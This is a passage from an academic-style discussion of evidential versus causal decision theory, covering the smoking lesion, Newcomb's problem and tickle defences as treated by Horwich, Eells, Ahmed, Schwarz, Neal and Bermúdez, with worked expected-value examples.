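| Stay | −0.05 | −0.25 |

Deliberating in Eells's way makes this worse. The man leans towards going, takes this inclination as evidence that there is popcorn, and becomes more confident that he should go. By the end, going may give him no further evidence of popcorn, because he is already convinced there is some.

An evidentialist can answer that the man ought to know why he is leaning towards going. If his calculation rather than the screen made him lean that way, the leaning is no evidence of popcorn, and he should stay in his seat. Sobel mentions another version that avoids this reply, in which the manager reliably predicts customers' choices and stocks popcorn accordingly. The man's calculation is then the sort of thing the manager would have foreseen. But this version is so similar to Newcomb's problem that a one-boxer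 like Horwich may think the man should go.

Khan finds a similar difficulty for Huttegger in Death in Damascus, where the other city looks safer whichever one the agent settles on. In her version, a woman in Damascus values survival at 10, and fleeing to Aleppo reduces the payoff by 1. If *a* is the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the woman stays in Damascus, and *b* the probability given that she flees, staying is worth 10*a* and fleeing is worth 9 − 10*b*. The acts are equally good when *a* + *b* = 0.9.

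With the boxes, by contrast, the choice depends on the difference between the two probabilities. As they come together, the difference is bound to fall below a tenth of a percentage point, and taking both boxes becomes the better option. The woman's choice depends on their sum, which need not change at all. Suppose *a* starts at 0.01 and *b* at 0.99, and they move towards each other at the same rate. Both finish at 0.5, so staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, and the woman becomes certain that she will stay. If *b* had started at 0.8, she would have become certain that she would flee. A causal theorist who deliberates as James Joyce recommends becomes certain of neither, and ends up with a probability of fleeing slightly below one half. Khan shows that Huttegger's deliberator could match this only if the probabilities moved in a very particular way.

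Khan groups the smoking problem with Newcomb's, so her result does not affect Horwich's claim that the smoker may smoke. It does count against the more ambitious hope, which Horwich never shared, that self-knowledge would make the causal theory unnecessary.

### The right act for the wrong reason

Sobel returned to Eells's dynamic defence in 1994 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, concluded that even when the evidential theory recommends the right act, it does so for the wrong reason. His criticism of Eells also fits Horwich's smoker well, who smokes because abstaining would bring no good news, whereas a causal theorist smokes because abstaining would do nothing to prevent cancer.

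These reasons can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the original smoker doesn't know whether they have the desire, and a questionnaire would tell them. The two answers are equally likely, and they would smoke after either one. Taking the questionnaire is worth the average of −441 and −49, which is −245. Abstaining without taking it is worth −108, provided abstaining in ignorance is still good evidence against the lesion. On the evidential calculation, they should give up as many as 137 units to avoid learning whether they have the desire. The causal theorist would smoke in any case, and has no reason to give up anything to avoid the questionnaire.

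Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, offer a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with 90% probability after tails and green with 90% probability after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay a dollar to make any later light red. The kidnappers wipe his memory between rounds. John now sees red, and he is certain that he would make the same choice each time.

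If John doesn't pay, his credence that he faces torture is 0.9. If he does, he will see either two reds, which leaves torture 90% likely, or green followed by red, which makes it 50% likely. He can't tell which of these cases he is in, so his credence if he pays is between 0.5 and 0.9. According to the evidential theory, he should therefore pay if he minds torture enough, although paying does nothing except spoil the evidence. Knowing his own desires doesn't help him, because they have nothing to do with the coin.

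Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the argument depends on a disputed view about how people should reason when they don't know what time it is. They also think that requiring choices to be ratifiable would probably change the verdict. The case also involves memory loss and rigged lights, which makes it unlike everyday choices. Horwich could therefore accept that it is a problem for his theory and still maintain that everyday choices are not.

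Sobel's charge is harder for Horwich to answer this way, because it concerns an ordinary judgement. If asked why it would be silly to give up harmless cigarettes, most people would say that giving them up wouldn't do any good. Horwich can explain why they are right to smoke, but they give the causal theorist's explanation. He could reply that they do so because, in everyday life, the acts that bring good news are nearly always the ones that do some good. Anyone who calls good news the wrong sort of reason, without further argument, is assuming that the causal theory is true.

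Huttegger directs the same charge at causal theorists. They take both boxes even when they believe that something other than their beliefs, desires and decision rule is influencing their choice, and he suggests that in that situation they too may choose correctly for the wrong reasons.

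## Ahmed's later defence and the replies to it

The unusual smokers who cause trouble for Horwich can't tell what they want, or their lesion influences them in a way they can't detect. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed (2014) asks whether realistic cases of this kind exist. In chapter 4, he goes through medical, economic and psychological examples and argues that evidential decision theory doesn't give clearly wrong advice in any of them. According to Weirich's (2015) review of the book, Ahmed also thinks that the theory is simpler than causal decision theory because it doesn't rely on information about causal relations, and that causal theorists therefore need to find cases where using this information leads to better choices. Ahmed was still defending the theory in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), a short introduction in which he recommends thinking about what decisions reveal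 instead of what they cause.

Ahmed accepts that the theories disagree in some realistic versions of the Prisoners' Dilemma. Alice and Bob each have $1,000 in front of them, which they can take or leave, and each receives a million dollars if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. If Alice thinks Bob is like her, leaving her money is evidence that he will leave his. Under evidential decision theory, she should leave it if she is more than 50.05% confident that he will choose as she does, whereas under causal decision theory she should take it. As Schwarz remarks in his discussion of the chapter, neither answer is obviously wrong.

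### What Ahmed takes from Horwich

Ahmed answers the smoking lesion with a version of the tickle defence that has two premises. The first is that the lesion leads people to smoke only by affecting the beliefs and desires they have before they decide. The second is that the smoker knows enough about those beliefs and desires that the choice reveals nothing more about them.

Ahmed draws most clearly on Horwich, whom he cites, in defending the premise about self-knowledge. Ahmed's index also points to mentions of Horwich in the sections that introduce Newcomb's problem, discuss psychological examples and survey deflationary responses. Otherwise the two defences are mainly parallel. Both endorse smoking in the smoking lesion case and taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and both count the causal theory's complexity against it.

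In chapter 7, Ahmed argues that people should take one box because those who do end up richer, on average, than those who take both. Since both groups want only money, he thinks the higher average return is a reason to do the same. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, replies on behalf of the causal theory by distinguishing doing well because of one's decisions from doing well because of one's opportunities. Most people who take one box have a million dollars in front of them, unlike most people who take both.

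The argument from averages might seem to favour abstaining in the original smoking example, where abstainers get cancer less often than smokers. Ahmed can still defend smoking there, because the smoker knows something that separates them from the average smoker or abstainer. Among people who have the desire and know it, smokers do better on average by 10 units (−441 against −451). Neal quotes a passage in which Ahmed says that nobody facing Newcomb's problem has evidence that sets them apart from the others who face it in any relevant way. If so, choosing the act with the better average among people who know what you know means smoking in the first problem and taking one box in the second.

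Ahmed reaches a different verdict on an experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their final choice from their earlier answers. One box held 20 points and the other held either 250 points or nothing. Supposedly, 92% of the people who took only the uncertain box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. The evidential calculation gives an expected 230 points for taking only the uncertain box and 62.5 for taking both. Of the 40 people, 65% took only the uncertain box.

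Ahmed suggests that the participants thought the program worked by detecting whatever caused their initial inclinations. Anyone who had noticed their own inclination would then learn nothing more about the prediction by choosing, so under evidential decision theory they should take both boxes. Neal agrees that this follows, but sees little reason to think the participants thought the program worked that way. Horwich's objection to Eells is also relevant, since people who notice an inclination may still not know whether they will act on it.

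### Trying to smoke

Bas van Fraassen described a lesion that violates the premise about beliefs and desires. It affects whether people who intend to smoke actually manage to do so. Suppose that the smoker's credence in the lesion is 0.5, and that people with and without it are equally likely to try to smoke. Of those who try, 90% succeed if they have the lesion and 30% succeed if they don't. Someone who succeeds has the lesion with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. With the same payoffs as before, the evidential values are:

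| | Credence in the lesion | Evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.75 | −367.5 |
| Try to smoke | 0.5 | −249 |
| Do not try | 0.5 | −255 |

If the choice is between smoking and not trying, evidential decision theory recommends not trying. But Ahmed replies that smoking isn't an option, since the person can only try to smoke and can't ensure that they succeed. Trying is no evidence of the lesion, and it is worth 6 units more than not trying. The difference is the pleasure of smoking multiplied by the 60% chance of success.

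Schwarz thinks this reply is right. It follows a strategy recommended in the abstract of a talk, *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, which argues that cases where the theories disagree are rare and can often be handled by changing some other part of the problem's description. The change works here because the lesion acts only after the person has tried. If the lesion also made people more likely to try, trying would be bad news unless the smoker already knew about whatever was prompting them.

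### Abstaining for a known reason

Schwarz is more worried about the premise that smokers know their own desires. He rejects the argument Ahmed takes from Horwich, and also points out that the premise fits awkwardly with Ahmed's account of belief and desire. Earlier in the book, Ahmed invites readers to think of a person's beliefs and desires as just a complicated pattern of preferences, which the person could have without knowing it.

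Ahmed has another argument that requires less self-knowledge. As Schwarz reconstructs it, the smoker needs to know only that smoking would be worse news than abstaining and that, if they abstain, this will be why. Suppose evidential decision theory recommends that this smoker abstain, and they do. They learn that they abstained because smoking was worse news. This may show that they are inclined to follow the evidential theory, but it is no evidence about whether they have the lesion.

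Abstaining therefore leaves their credence in the lesion at, say, 0.5. Smoking must leave it at 0.5 as well, because

P(lesion) = P(smoke) × P(lesion | smoke) + P(abstain) × P(lesion | abstain)

and the two conditional credences can't average 0.5 if one of them equals 0.5 and the other doesn't. But then smoking was no evidence of the lesion, and so wasn't bad news after all. This contradicts the starting assumption, so Ahmed concludes that the evidential theory could not have recommended abstaining.

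### An overwhelming desire

Schwarz tests the argument by asking what the lesion would have to do to make smoking informative for someone who doesn't know their own desires. If it made people smoke without going through their reasoning, the case would be too much like van Fraassen's. So the lesion has to make smoking a rational choice for the people who have it. The choice has to be rational by the evidential theory's standards, because the example shouldn't depend on the causal theory being correct. A slightly stronger liking for cigarettes isn't enough, because people who followed the evidential theory would still abstain for fear of cancer.

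In the version he calls Smoking Lesion 2, a gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone else has at most a weak desire to smoke. The person making the decision doesn't have the gene but doesn't know this. They slightly prefer smoking to not smoking and strongly prefer not getting cancer.

Suppose that all carriers of the gene smoke, that a quarter of other people do, and that the person's credence that they have the gene is 0.5. Their credence is then 0.8 conditional on smoking and zero conditional on abstaining. If the outcomes are valued by how much the person actually cares about them, the evidential expected value of smoking is −392 and that of abstaining is −10. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends abstaining, while smoking is still better by 10 units on the causal calculation.

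Ahmed's argument doesn't apply to this person because they don't know that smoking is bad news. For all they know, they are a carrier, and a carrier wants cigarettes so much that learning they were going to smoke would be good news even if it meant cancer.

It doesn't seem to help Ahmed to require only that the person knows smoking is a sign of cancer. They do know that, but abstaining for this reason gives them evidence about the gene, because a carrier's desire to smoke would have outweighed the fear of cancer. The argument needs a reason that the person knows they have and that reveals nothing about their desires when they act on it. Schwarz's example doesn't seem to contain one.

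The example is less convincing about the hidden desire itself. People would normally notice a craving that mattered more to them than avoiding cancer, and someone who felt only a mild liking for cigarettes could infer that they didn't have the gene. Smoking would then be no further bad news, as Horwich says. Schwarz answers that many popular psychological theories allow people to act on desires they don't know about. He isn't fully convinced that his example is coherent, but he thinks that if it is, it is a problem for the evidential theory even if the example is unrealistic. Ahmed's chapter defends the theory only in realistic cases, so it would need a further argument that unrealistic ones don't matter.

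### A lesion that changes how people decide

Ahmed calls it absurd to suppose that a lesion causes smoking by making people more likely to follow a particular decision rule. A realistic lesion would also cause smoking among people who had never heard of it. These people don't regard smoking as a sign of anything, so they would make the same choice whether they followed evidential or causal decision theory. The lesion must therefore influence them in some other way.

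Neal accepts this reasoning for a population that includes such people, and describes one that doesn't. At first, everyone mistakenly believes that smoking and cancer are correlated because of a common cause. Everyone wants to smoke, but wants much more to avoid cancer. Some smoke and others abstain. Researchers later find that smoking and cancer really are correlated now, and a randomised trial shows that smoking doesn't cause cancer. Interviews reveal no difference between smokers' and abstainers' beliefs and desires, and everyone learns all this.

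Neal thinks the only explanation left is that something like a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to use a rule that leads them to smoke, such as causal decision theory. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, provides a formal framework that could represent this. His model of the smoking lesion has variables for the lesion, smoking, cancer and the decision theory a person follows. In Neal's explanation, the lesion would be a cause of the decision theory variable.

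Eells had ruled this out for rational people, but Neal replies that doing so assumes everyone involved has already worked out the correct rule. The long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that people can try to be rational, think carefully about decision theory for decades, and still be mistaken.

Suppose that 80% of people with the lesion and 20% of people without it use a rule that leads them to smoke. The evidential values are the original −392 for smoking and −108 for abstaining, and noticing a desire to smoke doesn't change them, because everyone has that desire. Neal says that evidential decision theory seems to recommend abstaining, and he thinks this advice is wrong. He compares the case to discovering that people who make sensible decisions get cancer more often than people who make foolish ones, in which case it would be odd to try to avoid cancer by making a foolish decision.

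Neal then challenges anyone who would abstain in this case to explain why they would smoke when the lesion works through desire. Horwich can answer that in Neal's case the smoker gets the bad news only by choosing. But this answer commits him to giving up harmless cigarettes in that case, which is what critics originally accused the evidential theory of recommending.

An evidentialist might hope to avoid this by already knowing which rule they use:

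| | Does not know which rule they use | Knows they use one that leads to abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −392 | −98 |
| Abstain | −108 | −108 |

Someone who knows they use a rule that normally leads to abstaining has a credence of 0.2 in the lesion whether or not they smoke, so smoking is better by 10 units. But Horwich can't rely on this, because the same kind of self-knowledge would remove his reason for taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

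He would probably do better to accept that people should abstain in Neal's case, but deny that the intuition about ordinary smokers carries over to it. Neal admits that his judgements here are intuitive. He is also less sure than in the usual case that an abstainer could have done better, because people without the lesion would have to make an unusual effort to reason as smokers do. He grants that his story is rather implausible, though not much more so than the usual one.

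Ahmed can therefore still maintain that no realistic lesion works like this. But Neal points out that Ahmed allows a common cause to affect how people deliberate when he discusses the Prisoners' Dilemma. Alice may resemble Bob in how she reasons as well as in what she wants, so her choice can still be evidence about his even if she knows her own desires. The lesion must therefore be absurd because it influences reasoning about smoking in a population where everyone knows about the correlation, which is a much narrower objection than that it influences reasoning at all.

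### Whether realistic cases divide the theories

José Luis Bermúdez goes further than Ahmed. In a chapter of *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), a collection Ahmed edited, Bermúdez argues that evidential and causal decision theory agree even about realistic versions of Newcomb's problem. Gallow's review, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, explains the argument with an example. You have a cheque in a sealed envelope and must decide whether to give £1,000 to the evil genius who wrote it. She made it out for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would pay her, and for £1,000 if she predicted that you wouldn't. Her predictions are right 60% of the time.

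If we accept that figure, the evidential expected value of paying is £599,400 and that of keeping the money is £400,600. But Bermúdez thinks that in a realistic case you could get all the readily available information about the prediction before choosing. Your choice would then give you no new evidence about the cheque, and on both theories you should keep the £1,000.

Gallow expects readers to find this surprising, because people seem to face such choices all the time. Someone who votes gains evidence that others like them are voting too, although their own vote will almost certainly make no difference. A Calvinist who resists temptation gains evidence that God long ago chose them for heaven. Bermúdez doesn't deny that people make these decisions. He uses "Newcomb problem" only for decisions on which the two theories disagree, and denies that they disagree on these. Gallow notes that other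 contributors to the book use the term differently, so part of the dispute is verbal.

Another question is how much people can find out before they choose. Gallow says that Bermúdez's argument is closely related to Eells's tickle defence, although Eells was defending evidential decision theory, not arguing that Newcomb problems don't exist. Bermúdez's argument is therefore open to Horwich's objection to Eells. Voters may know exactly which candidate they want to win without knowing whether people who share that preference and reason as they do will vote.

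Bermúdez also challenged his opponents to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could come to have the necessary conditional probabilities. Neal responds by describing a predictor who sorts people into categories, perhaps by height, place of birth and whether they have studied philosophy. In one of his examples, 80% of people are in a group where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a group where 55% do. The predictor puts a million dollars in the box for everyone in the smaller group and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the larger one. These predictions are right for 77% of those who take one box and 77% of those who take both.

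People who know their own group and the predictor's method already know how likely the million is, so under evidential decision theory they should take both boxes. But if the only relevant thing they know is that the predictions are 77% accurate, one box is worth $770,000 on the evidential calculation and both are worth $231,000. Neal accepts that real people know a great deal about themselves, and that some of it might make them doubt that the 77% applies to them. He considers it an empirical question whether anyone could set up the boxes without raising that doubt. The predictor could help by not telling people which categories it uses.
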